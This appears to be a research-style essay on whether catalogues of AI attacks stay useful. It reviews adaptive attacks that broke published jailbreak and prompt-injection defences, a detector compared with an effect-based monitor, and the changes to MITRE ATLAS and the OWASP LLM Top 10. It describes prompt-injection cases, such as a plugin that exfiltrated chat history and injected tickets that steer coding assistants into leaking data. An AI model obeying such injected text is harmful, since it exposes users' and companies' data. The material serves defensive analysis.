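A durable technique should survive defences aimed at the technique as a whole. Many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection seemed to defeat these techniques because they stopped nearly every attack their inventors tried. But most of those tests used fixed collections of old attack strings, or general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence.

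Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 such defences again, adapting to each one. Their attacks all repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working and uses the promising ones to propose more. The researchers ran this loop with several kinds of program, and also held a competition for more than 500 human attackers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

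Two of the defences make the user's real task more prominent in the model's input. Old attack strings succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that Meta had trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters placed around a model let through 71% of attacks. On a selection of the tests, human contestants together beat every defence, while the automated search had a 69% success rate.

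Zhan and colleagues had a similar result in an earlier study of indirect injection. They got past all eight defences they examined, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents are still limited in scope. The evidence is therefore stronger for text than for attacks through what an agent sees on a page.

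Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could also see the defence's confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately left aside how much effort it took. The Pyramid of Pain ranks effort, so their result does not settle how hard prompt injection has become. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the time needed to break a model as a rough measure of effort. The speaker thinks some safeguards have improved a great deal, though all remain vulnerable. A technique can therefore stay in a catalogue for years while becoming too slow or expensive for casual attackers.

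### The long history of adversarial examples

Prompt injection is too recent to show whether a technique can last for decades. Evasion, which uses altered inputs called adversarial examples, has a longer record. The early papers on it that Nasr and colleagues cite date from 2013 and 2014, and the attack still works.

Researchers have since proposed many defences. Leading conferences published them, and other researchers regularly broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. Some defenders added a second model to detect altered inputs, but attackers found inputs that fooled both models. Others trained the model on a fixed set of altered examples, which failed as soon as the attacker produced new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that searches for new adversarial examples throughout has given meaningful robustness. It protects only against the range of attacks included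 in the search.

New attacks and defences replaced old ones for more than ten years, but a general entry on evasion would have needed little revision. The parallel with language models is imperfect, because programs that used little compute could reliably find adversarial images and did so much better than people. Skilled people still often do better than programs at attacking language models. That could make prompt injection somewhat harder to automate, but it gives no reason to expect the technique to disappear sooner.

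### Attackers' habits and models' properties

Prompt injection doesn't fit very well with the explanation that ATT&CK's techniques last because intruders find it hard to learn new ways of working. The attackers in several of these studies were programs, which have no habits to unlearn. They found working injections because the models they attacked would follow instructions from a source that should have had no authority.

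The transfer results also suggest that the cause lies in the models. One participant in the Gray Swan competition submitted most or all of a group of 63 nearly identical texts, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think the models share a weakness because their developers all train them to follow instructions. This seems the most likely explanation, though similar training data could also contribute.

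Habit does matter at the level of methods. The competition's most widely effective templates came mainly from individuals who each found one that worked and kept using it. A defender who learned to recognise such a template could stop that person for a while, much as Bianco's pyramid predicts, but the next attacker could run a search program instead.

The contrast with ATT&CK is one of degree. Intruders can read passwords from the memory of LSASS only because Windows keeps them there, so that technique also depends on a property of the system. But intruders have many ways to get credentials, and their habits help explain which ones they choose. Prompt injection depends almost entirely on a property of the models. The technique is therefore independent of any group of attackers, and a change in the models could end it for everyone who adopts the changed versions, however experienced the attackers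 are.

### What would retire prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection would stop working if models could reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only meant to read. Text in an email could then not direct the model, however the attacker phrased it.

StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, was an attempt at this. It trains a model to keep to its task when text in a separate data section contains instructions to do something else. The attack succeeded in every case tested, usually by making the text in the data section look like an instruction from the system. So marking the boundary isn't enough if an attack can make the model ignore it.

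In the opinion piece *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, Cheah (2026) argues that prompt injection exploits what language models are meant to do, and that developers have accepted the risk in exchange for usefulness. He doubts that anyone can remove the risk completely. People sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a list of tasks emailed by a manager. So the model would have to work out who has the authority to give which instructions, which is harder than recognising where a document begins and ends.

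Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop jailbreaks, because a chatbot's user is supposed to give it instructions. To end jailbreaking, developers would need a model that withholds prohibited content however the request is worded, or one that cannot produce it at all.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model instead, by limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. With those changes, prompt injection would still belong in a catalogue, but attackers could use it for fewer tactics.

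### Whether a durable entry can still be useful

Any entry will last if it is vague enough. "The attacker gives the system input that makes it misbehave" would never go out of date, but a security team couldn't use it to work out what to look for. Prompt injection is not much more specific. It covers emails, web pages and images in any wording, and some of its durability must come from the breadth of the definition.

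This is mostly a problem for detection. Credential dumping is a broad entry too, but any tool that reads LSASS memory has to access that process, so defenders can monitor it. Injected text has no comparable feature to monitor. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful texts looked harmless out of context, often like routine office notices, and that a filter strict enough to catch them would block many legitimate messages. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest comparing files and datasets by similarity, so that a slightly altered copy of a known malicious item still matches. That should keep an indicator useful a little longer, but an adaptive attacker can produce text that resembles nothing on the list.

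Piet and colleagues' work allows a rough measurement of the trade-off. Their main detector learned the wording of jailbreaks and retrained itself every week. They also built a monitor that ignored wording. It separated a suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, attached the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checked whether a model answered them. When both systems were set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks and the monitor missed 4.1%. But the monitor caught some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed, so looking for an attack's effect was the more durable approach.

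Defenders of the catalogues can reply that a broad technique is only the top layer. Sub-techniques and procedures hold the detail, which editors can replace without changing the technique, as ATT&CK's editors can with SQL injection.

How well this works depends on what defines the sub-technique. Indirect prompt injection is defined by the route the attack takes. A company can learn from this that outside content is dangerous and that an agent reading it should have few permissions, whatever the attacker writes. A sub-technique for encoded requests would be easier to turn into a detection rule, but fixed encodings are among the templates that had almost no success in Franco's tests. The reply is therefore convincing for system designers but rather weak for people who write detection rules.

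Procedures have the opposite weakness, because they are precise but soon out of date. They still show how an attack fitted together, but a company that tests its defences only with texts from past incidents could easily get the kind of near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues later overturned.

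## What ATLAS has added, renamed and removed since 2021

ATLAS had 30 techniques when MITRE opened the website in June 2021 and about 101 in May 2026. It grew this much even though its editors can replace the detail beneath a technique without changing the technique itself, which in principle could have let the catalogue cover years of new attacks with few changes to its list of techniques. MITRE has also renamed many entries and widened some definitions, but it appears to have removed very little.

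### The size of each release

Release notes such as MITRE's *March 2022* (2022) give the number of tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and case studies in a version of ATLAS. The November 2025 numbers come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog. The May 2026 numbers come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts.

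| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | MITRE |
| March 2022 (3.0.0) | 12 | 33 | 17 | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 | CyberDefenders |

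CyberDefenders gives a total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques for May 2026. The figure of 69 sub-techniques comes from subtracting the techniques from that total. Statements that ATLAS has "170 techniques" are probably counting sub-techniques too.

MITRE's notes also need some care, because the year in the heading of *July 2022* (2022) must be wrong. The note describes version 2.0.1, which came out between the June and October releases of 2021. It lists 16 tactics, four more than the note from March 2022, so the heading makes it look as if MITRE reversed itself within months.

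ATLAS grew much faster after September 2025. The number of techniques rose by 36 between June 2021 and September 2025, and by another 35 in the following eight months. The number of case studies rose by 20 in the first period and by 24 in the second.

Even within the first period, much of the growth seems to have come late. ATLAS had 45 tactics and techniques in March 2022, "over 50" in November 2023 according to Inside Cybersecurity, and 81 by September 2025. "Over 50" is too vague to calculate a precise rate, but it doesn't suggest rapid growth in 2022 and 2023. ATLAS is still less than half the size of ATT&CK's catalogue for company networks, which MITRE says had 227 techniques in October 2026.

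### Why the number of tactics fell and then rose

The number of tactics fell from 16 to 12 in March 2022 and was back at 16 by November 2025. The creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 data file give a more ordinary explanation than MITRE dropping a quarter of its tactics and later changing its mind.

At launch, ATLAS had 14 tactics from ATT&CK and only two of its own, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In early 2022 MITRE rewrote the borrowed material for machine learning and gave it ATLAS identifiers. That January, it created new records for ten of the borrowed tactics, which made 12 with the original two.

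MITRE did not say why it left out the other four, which were Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), Credential Access (such as stealing passwords), Command and Control (sending orders to compromised machines) and Lateral Movement (moving from one system to another). All four describe what an intruder does inside a company's network. A reasonable guess is that the editors had nothing specific to machine learning to list under them, and that ATT&CK already covered the more general techniques.

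All four tactics have since come back. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access returned in October 2023, when MITRE was adding entries on language models. Command and Control followed in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The September 2025 release already included Command and Control among its 15 tactics, so Vectra AI can't be right that it was added in November 2025 as the 16th.

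Lateral Movement shows why a borrowed tactic might become worth including. Its definition now mentions places an intruder in an AI system might go, such as the registry where a company stores its models or the databases its applications search. It also describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user's account. Intruders have long tried to move through networks, but few companies had an agent worth targeting in 2022.

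ATLAS therefore has the same 16 tactics that it had at launch, although MITRE has rewritten most of the definitions. Since May 2021, the editors have more than tripled the number of techniques but added no aim specific to AI. This fits the expectation that attackers' aims change least, but it is also partly because the tactics are so broad. Almost any harm to an AI system can go under Impact, so only a very unusual attack would need a new tactic.

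### From "ML" to "AI"

The most extensive rename replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout the catalogue. Technique AML.T0005 is Create Proxy ML Model in *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy of the entries that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stored in November 2024. In the July 2026 file, AML.T0005 is Create Proxy AI Model. The tactic ML Attack Staging became AI Attack Staging, and Evade ML Model became Evade AI Model.

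MITRE most likely made the change in April 2025. Of the 12 tactics that existed in March 2022, 11 were last modified on 9 April 2025, and MITRE edited the other one again that October. The tactics it created in 2023 and 2024 have no later modification date, but their definitions do not use "ML", so there was nothing to replace. The editors missed at least one instance, as the definition of Persistence still refers to "modified ML artifacts".

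This rename has very little to do with attacks. A language model is a machine-learning model, so the old word was still accurate, and replacing it did not change which attacks work. The new word is probably just the one most readers now use for these systems.

MITRE shortened other names. AML.T0001, in which an attacker looks up known weaknesses in the type of model a victim uses, was called Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis in the 2024 copy. It is now called Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis. Again, the behaviour and identifier stayed the same.

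Old names can stay in use long after MITRE drops them. Vectra AI's guide covers releases up to February 2026 but still calls the two original tactics ML Model Access and ML Attack Staging. Readers should be able to avoid this problem by using identifiers, but the guide gives ML Model Access the identifier AML.TA0004, which belongs to Initial Access in MITRE's file. A security team that copied this identifier would file its evidence under the wrong tactic, so it's safer to take both names and identifiers from MITRE's data.

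### How LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation

In September 2025 MITRE renamed a technique called LLM Plugin Compromise. In this case the old name really had dated.

When MITRE announced a set of entries on language models in late 2023, it cited an incident called ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak as one of the reasons. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, use outside services, for example to fetch a web page. The incident was an indirect prompt injection: a plugin read a malicious website containing the attacker's text, which took control of the chat session and made the model send the conversation's history to the attacker.

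OpenAI withdrew plugins in 2024. Developers kept connecting models to other software, but they usually called the connections tools and the whole system an agent. A reader looking for attacks on an agent's tools could easily have skipped an entry about plugins or assumed it described a discontinued product. The new name, AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers any function an agent can call, whichever company supplies it.

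MITRE also replaced "Compromise" with "Invocation", which is arguably the more useful correction. "Compromise" implies that the attacker breaks into the plugin. In the ChatGPT case nobody needed to, because the plugin fetched a page as designed and the fault lay in what the model did with the text. An agent's email tool can likewise work as its developer intended while sending a confidential file to an attacker.

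Under both names, an attacker who influences the model can use whatever software the model has access to. MITRE therefore listed the change as an update to an existing technique and noted the previous name. In the same release, it added a separate, more specific technique for stealing data this way.

This revision partly widened the entry's scope, since "tool" includes much that nobody would have called a plugin. But the attack itself had not changed, so the entry remained useful even though its name was outdated, which is the mildest way for an entry to age. Suppose a company had tested its chatbot in 2023 by putting an instruction on a web page and checking whether the model acted on it through a plugin. The company would have to rebuild the test for an agent, but the idea behind it would still be sound.

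### Wider definitions and few removals

Rescoping is harder to spot than renaming because MITRE can change an entry's definition without changing its name or identifier. Comparing the entry's text at two dates is one way to find such changes.

AML.T0000 is about attackers who read what a company has published to learn how it uses AI. In November 2024 its definition covered publicly available research, and by July 2026 it also covered technical documentation. The old wording was somewhat too narrow, since an attacker can learn as much from a manual as from a journal article. MITRE also widened Manipulate AI Model in July 2026 to include tampering with prompt templates. Both changes are what one would expect if the attacks persisted and the first definitions had fitted the systems of their time too closely.

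Retirements are much rarer. The table shows only one clear fall, of four tactics in 2022, and MITRE later restored all four. The September 2025 notes list new and updated techniques but no removals. According to Vectra AI, the November release added 18 techniques, and the total rose by the same number, from 66 to 84. So either MITRE removed none or the 18 is a net figure.

MITRE has mostly kept its early entries and edited them. In the July 2026 file, the 21 numbers from AML.T0000 to AML.T0020 contain only 19 techniques. MITRE may have deleted or merged two techniques, or it may never have used the two missing numbers. Most of the 19 still have a creation date in May 2021, including AML.T0000, AML.T0001 and AML.T0002.

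An entry's survival in ATLAS is limited evidence that the attack still works. An entry can stay because attackers still use the technique or because nobody has checked whether they do. The maturity levels do not distinguish these cases, because they do not depend on how recent the evidence is. Survival would be better evidence if the editors regularly checked old techniques against current systems and published their reasons for keeping them.

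### From occasional updates to monthly releases

MITRE lists 18 dated updates from June 2021 to October 2025, an average of about one every three months. The pace was uneven, with none between March and October 2024 and five in the first ten months of 2025. Some updates, such as the one in October 2021, added case studies but no techniques.

ATLAS went from version 5.1.0 in November 2025 to 5.4.0 in February 2026, so releases may have been close to monthly even before Cunningham and Dotter announced the new schedule in May 2026. MITRE now names releases by year and month, such as 2026.05 for the May 2026 release.

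CyberDefenders advises readers to cite a particular release instead of a fixed number of techniques. This matters most to companies that report how much of the matrix they can detect. A team that could detect all 66 techniques in September 2025 would have covered about 65% of the May 2026 release, even if none of its detections had got worse. Its managers might conclude that security had declined, or the team might write superficial rules for the newest entries to raise the percentage. The team could avoid both problems by comparing coverage of the same techniques over time and reporting the additions separately.

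### What explains the growth

Some of the additions are newly invented attacks. Prompt injection, for example, exploits a weakness that the classifiers in the 2020 matrix did not have, because they did not follow instructions. The late-2023 entries came partly from incidents that involved prompt injection.

Many other additions apply familiar attack techniques to AI systems. Vectra AI lists Escape to Host among the techniques that MITRE added in February 2026. ATT&CK already had a technique of that name, in which an attacker breaks out of a program's isolated environment to reach the underlying computer. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, from the same release, resembles the older practice of publishing malicious software and waiting for developers to install it.

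The case study SesameOp, which MITRE added in late 2025, is another example. The attackers had installed a backdoor and sent it orders through the programming interface of a legitimate AI assistant service instead of their own server, so the messages looked like normal traffic. Vectra AI connects this to a new technique, AI Service API. Intruders have long hidden their orders in traffic to ordinary web services, and only the choice of service was new. The AI system was not really the victim, so ATLAS now includes some attacks that only make use of AI.

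ATLAS has therefore grown more because of new kinds of system than because of new kinds of attack. Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, 13 have "AI Agent" or "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) in their names. Most of these involve reading, altering or stealing what such systems hold. For example, attackers were already taking passwords from configuration files before companies had AI agents, and now they can take them from an agent's configuration too.

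The number of contributors has grown too. A list MITRE published in March 2022 names contributors from 17 organisations, more than half of whom worked at MITRE or Microsoft. By late 2023 MITRE said it was collaborating with well over 100 organisations. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since an organisation can collaborate without writing anything. The catalogue also grew fairly slowly in those years, so having more partners was apparently not enough to make it grow quickly.

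Making submissions easier does not seem to have been enough either. In March 2022 MITRE introduced a form that assembled a case study into a file, which the contributor then emailed to MITRE. The number of case studies rose by only 18 over the next three and a half years.

Organised projects seem to have made the bigger difference. Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI, which began in 2024, with helping to develop, update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Those totals are equivalent to over a quarter of the techniques and sub-techniques in the May 2026 release and over a third of its case studies. Companies will probably produce more entries if they assign staff to a project with a deadline than if they are merely free to contribute.

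Contributors also influence which systems the catalogue covers. Zenity, which helped write the September 2025 entries, sells security for AI agents, so it was well placed to know how people attack them. A company that specialised in medical imaging would have contributed different techniques. Readers therefore cannot tell from that release whether agents are attracting more attacks than other systems.

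The record gives little support to another possible explanation for the growth, that MITRE lowered its standard of evidence. ATLAS has accepted academic research from early on, so there was little room to lower the standard. The number of techniques and sub-techniques per case study fell from 3.6 in June 2021 to about 3.0 in May 2026. It should have risen if the editors had begun to admit many unsupported ideas. Among the low-numbered entries, those that MITRE added later are also somewhat more likely to have the label "realized".

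The ratio is a crude measure, because case studies include demonstrations and one case can support many techniques. MITRE may also have loosened its standard, though the two rules that suggest this are not directly comparable, since one covers case studies and the other techniques. In 2022 MITRE asked that the attack in a submitted case study be against a production or commercial system. Since 2025 it has counted a technique as demonstrated if there is a demonstration on a "realistic" system.

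The most likely explanation is that new kinds of system gave the editors more to cover, and organised contributors then helped them write entries faster. The late-2023 entries support this, since MITRE added them in response to language models before the Secure AI project existed.

On this account, the additions do not mean that the older techniques failed. They do show a difference from ATT&CK, because ATLAS gives credentials in an agent's configuration their own entry, whereas ATT&CK's editors kept SQL injection inside a wider technique. A separate entry helps a defender who needs to know where to look, but it ties the wording to how developers currently build agents. "RAG" names one way to supply a model with documents, and if developers adopt another, RAG Credential Harvesting will need the same kind of correction as LLM Plugin Compromise.

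## How OWASP ranks its ten risks, and which entries have lasted

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications also had an entry on plugins, Insecure Plugin Design. After plugins fell out of use, MITRE renamed its entry, but OWASP dropped its own from the next edition. ATLAS has no size limit, whereas OWASP's list always has ten places, so its editors can add a risk only by removing another or merging two. Comparing the three editions, labelled 2023, 2025 and 2026, shows which risks the editors thought deserved a place.

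The comparison shows much less about attackers, because the list ranks risks to applications and does not describe what intruders do. Misinformation, seventh in 2026, needs no attacker. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells web-security testing, gives the example of an assistant that reports a serious but nonexistent flaw in some code, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. An attacker can cause Unbounded Consumption, the use of computing resources without limit, to run up a company's bill, but it can also happen because an agent is stuck in a loop, as one security researcher told ReversingLabs, a software-security company. Excessive Agency is a fault in how the application was built, with more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires.

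The 2026 edition has a diagram of how the risks combine in an attack. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the outer ring contains the entry points: Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning. The middle ring contains four risks that make an attack worse, including Excessive Agency. The centre contains the final harms: Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation.

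In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese technology site, Eric (2026) points out that attacks in this diagram run inwards, while defences start at the centre and work outwards. He argues that a company should first decide which final harm it can least tolerate, so there is no single correct order for fixing the ten risks. That seems right, and a good reason not to treat the ranking as a work schedule. For example, a hospital whose assistant summarises patients' notes might sensibly put Misinformation first.

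### How experts chose the 2023 and 2025 lists

For the 2023 edition, volunteers wrote up 43 possible risks and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, according to its introduction. Smaller teams then rewrote each entry, and OWASP put the drafts out for public comment. Members proposed and voted on entries again for the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security*, a guide for software developers, reports that the list has more than 600 contributors from at least 18 countries.

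Voting was a reasonable way to start because there were almost no incidents to count. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the group made its first list. But a vote measures what practitioners worry about, and the result depends on how the organisers group the candidates. If they had listed direct and indirect prompt injection separately, each might have received fewer votes than the single entry did. A high rank could therefore mean that a risk is serious, that it is well known, or that its definition is so broad that nearly every voter has met some form of it.

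### The incidents behind the 2026 edition

OWASP dates the 2026 edition 3 August 2026. For the first time, the project's leaders compared the vote with recorded incidents, collecting 7,714 from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. They then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assigned it to a risk. The records of 6,639 incidents, or 86%, had enough detail for the classifiers to sort them.

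Leaving out the other 1,075 distorts the count if brief records concern one kind of failure more often than others. For example, if all of them were prompt injections, they would make up 14% of the corpus, although nothing suggests the skew is that extreme.

Some of these records are also "incidents" only in a loose sense. A vulnerability database normally has one record per product flaw, no matter how often attackers have used it, if ever, while a harm database describes what happened to somebody. Combining them gives a useful picture of what people report about AI systems, but not a count of attacks.

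The final ranking gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders explain that the list is "a consensus product" and that one noisy year of data should not overrule practitioners. They add that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed sharply. Their caution seems sensible given the problems with the records.

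The vote and the incidents produced mostly similar rankings near the top of the list. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked high in both. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third with support from both, and Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026), called it the clearest case of agreement. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

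The largest disagreement was about Prompt Injection, which voters put first, as they had in the earlier editions. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to the OWASP document as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. At least ten risks must therefore have ranked above it by incidents, but the published list contains only nine others, so at least one risk that OWASP left off the list apparently had more recorded incidents than prompt injection.

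### What a weighting of three to one can explain

The obvious way to combine the two rankings is to average each entry's positions, giving the vote three times the weight of the incidents. With first place in the vote and an assumed twelfth place by incidents, Prompt Injection would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where a lower number means a higher rank. The other positions in this table are also assumptions, chosen to fit what OWASP and the trade press have said about each entry.

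| Entry | Position in the vote | Position by incidents | Weighted average | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 7 |

On these figures Prompt Injection would come third, and that does not depend much on their exact values. Even if the incidents put it eleventh, the best position outside the top ten, its average would be 3.5. To beat an entry that came second on both counts, it would have to be fourth or better by incidents. Alternatively, Sensitive Information Disclosure would have to be ninth or worse by incidents, which would contradict the reports that the vote and the incident record agree about it. So OWASP can't have produced the published order by averaging positions this way, even though the method gives a plausible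 result for Misinformation.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead of positions. It could have converted both the votes and the incidents to a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher is worse. Because the vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, Prompt Injection would then stay ahead of Sensitive Information Disclosure if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. If it trailed by 60 points on incidents, it would need to lead by more than 20 points in the vote, which is possible if voters were nearly unanimous.

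The scale used for the incident score matters a great deal. If the score were each risk's share of all incidents, the differences between risks would be much smaller. Sensitive Information Disclosure might have 20% of the incidents and Prompt Injection 2%, and Prompt Injection could make up that 18-point deficit with a lead of just over 6 points in the vote. Incidents would still officially count for 25% of the total, but they would affect the order much less.

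The leaders' remark about moving an entry by a "tier" suggests a third possibility, that voters sort the risks into groups and strong evidence can move a risk only to the next group. Prompt Injection could then lose some standing and still rank first, depending on how OWASP orders the entries within a group.

ReversingLabs and Invicti both report the weights, but neither gives the formula, the votes for each risk or the number of incidents in each category, so nobody can check that the scores lead to the published order. Invicti also says that Prompt Injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents. The editors may have adjusted the result because of that explanation, in which case the ranking depends on whether it is true. But ReversingLabs says that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank, which suggests that the editors only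 calculated a weighted score and that the explanation did not affect the ranking.

### Why prompt injection is rare in the incident record

OWASP says the low count understates the danger because of a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database.

This could be partly true. The defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had stopped nearly all the old attack strings, so they might well defeat a casual attacker who copies a prompt from the internet. Limits on what the model can do would also reduce the count. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes log-in software, told ReversingLabs that if a manipulated agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The injection in that example succeeds, but the company has little to report.

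But most of the same defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences that are falling behind seem unlikely to explain why almost no successful attacks are on record, unless limits on permissions prevent most attacks from succeeding. That may be the case, but the incident counts can't confirm it.

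Voters ranked Sensitive Information Disclosure second, so companies presumably also spend money on preventing it, yet it has plenty of recorded incidents. The comparison is imperfect because many leaks start when employees accidentally give a model confidential data, which a filter aimed at attackers won't prevent. Still, concern and spending are evidently not enough to eliminate recorded incidents.

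The defense effect is also a weak explanation because it makes almost any incident count compatible with a high ranking. OWASP could take a high count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low one as evidence that teams are working hard against it. Citadelo, a security-testing company, goes further and says successful prompt injection in production systems is becoming rarer. The 2026 figures can't show a decline, since OWASP has no earlier count to compare them with. To test its explanation, OWASP could compare similar applications with strong and weak defenses, or publish how many attempts the defenses blocked.

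Under-reporting would also produce a low count, even if defences had no effect. The maker of software that customers install usually has to publish a notice telling them to update when a flaw is found, but a company can fix its own chatbot quietly, and the flaw may never be entered in a vulnerability database. The company may not even know about the attack, because an agent that follows an injected instruction acts through its own valid account.

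New laws may not help much with this. Since 11 September 2026, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and those reports go first to authorities. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026), an article on agents' permissions, describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere". A business that finds a poisoned email in its assistant's inbox would often have nothing to report under a rule about products.

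The best explanation may be that reports describe prompt injections by their consequences. The 2026 edition gives the example of an attacker who writes instructions in an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. Anyone may be able to write there, but a developer's assistant treats the text as trusted and acts on it with the developer's permissions, copying private code or the contents of a database. A news report would probably call this a data leak. A classifier limited to one label might reasonably assign Sensitive Information Disclosure, or Excessive Agency because the assistant had access to so much.

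If this happens often, risks at the centre of OWASP's diagram should have many incidents and the ways in should have few. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation, both at the centre, rank high in the record, and Prompt Injection, a way in, ranks low. This explanation accounts for more of the pattern than the defense effect, which applied to only one entry. It would be weaker if Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning also had many incidents, although investigators are more likely to name the cause of a supply-chain attack because they can trace the bad component.

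OWASP could test this by having people read a sample of the 6,639 incidents and label both how each failure began and what it caused. If many leaks and harmful agent actions began with an injection, the present count is too low and the defense effect isn't needed to explain most of the gap. If few did, attackers may use prompt injection less than practitioners believe. That possibility deserves more attention than it gets in the published explanations, because attackers can often get what they want with a stolen password.

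Until somebody does this work, Prompt Injection's first place remains an expert judgement. There are good reasons for it, particularly that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, but the incident corpus neither confirms nor refutes it.

### The entries across three editions

The 2023 names in this table come from the first edition and its minor update, version 1.1, which CrowdStrike's guide to the list uses. A dash means the edition has no separate entry.

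| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | Same name, with more about agents in 2026 |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Improper Output Handling | Renamed in 2025, wider in 2026 |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Renamed and widened in 2025 |
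| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Unbounded Consumption | Renamed and widened in 2025 |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Supply Chain | Name shortened in 2025 |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Same name |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | – | – | Retired in 2025, with related material under Excessive Agency |
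| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 3. Excessive Agency | Same name |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Misinformation | Renamed and rescoped in 2025 |
| 10. Model Theft | – | – | Partly merged into Unbounded Consumption in 2025 |
| – | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Added in 2025, renamed and widened in 2026 |
| – | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added in 2025 |

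Eight of the ten original entries remain in some form, three of them with their names unchanged. Only the 2025 edition replaced any entries, dropping two and adding two. Because the list is limited to ten, an entry may be dropped to make room for another even if the risk it describes still exists.

The 2025 list had two or three new entries, depending on whether Misinformation counts as new. Strategize Your Career counts it, while a reference page titled *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* counts only System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Misinformation moved the focus of the earlier Overreliance entry from people who trust a model's answer too much to the false answer itself. Both are part of the same failure, though, and Invicti notes that the 2025 text still treated it mainly as a problem of users trusting fluent answers. It makes more sense to call Misinformation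 a renamed Overreliance with a changed scope.

The 2026 text moved further from the original idea by including false answers that go straight into another program or agent, which may act on them before any person sees them. "Overreliance" would have been a poor name for that, since a program that receives bad data isn't being too trusting. The 2025 rename was therefore useful in a way that OWASP may not have fully expected.

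Excessive Agency is probably the best example of a durable entry on the list. It was already eighth in 2023, although another web page titled *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes it as new in 2025. The first edition attributed it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and OWASP still gives the same three causes. In 2023 most applications were chatbots or took only one step with a tool, so the entry described a danger that few companies had yet created.

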